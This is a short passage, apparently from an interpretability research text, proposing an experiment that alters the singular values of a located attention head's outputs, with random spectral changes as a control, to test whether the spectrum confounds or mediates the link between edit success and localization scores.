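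Matching alone would not show whether the spectrum is a confounder or a mediator. Researchers could test this by altering only the singular values of a located head's outputs, as *Before Attention Sinks Form* does for hidden states, then retraining the edit and recomputing the localization score. Random spectral changes of equal size would serve as a control. If the spectrum is a confounder, altering it should change both the edit's success and the score.
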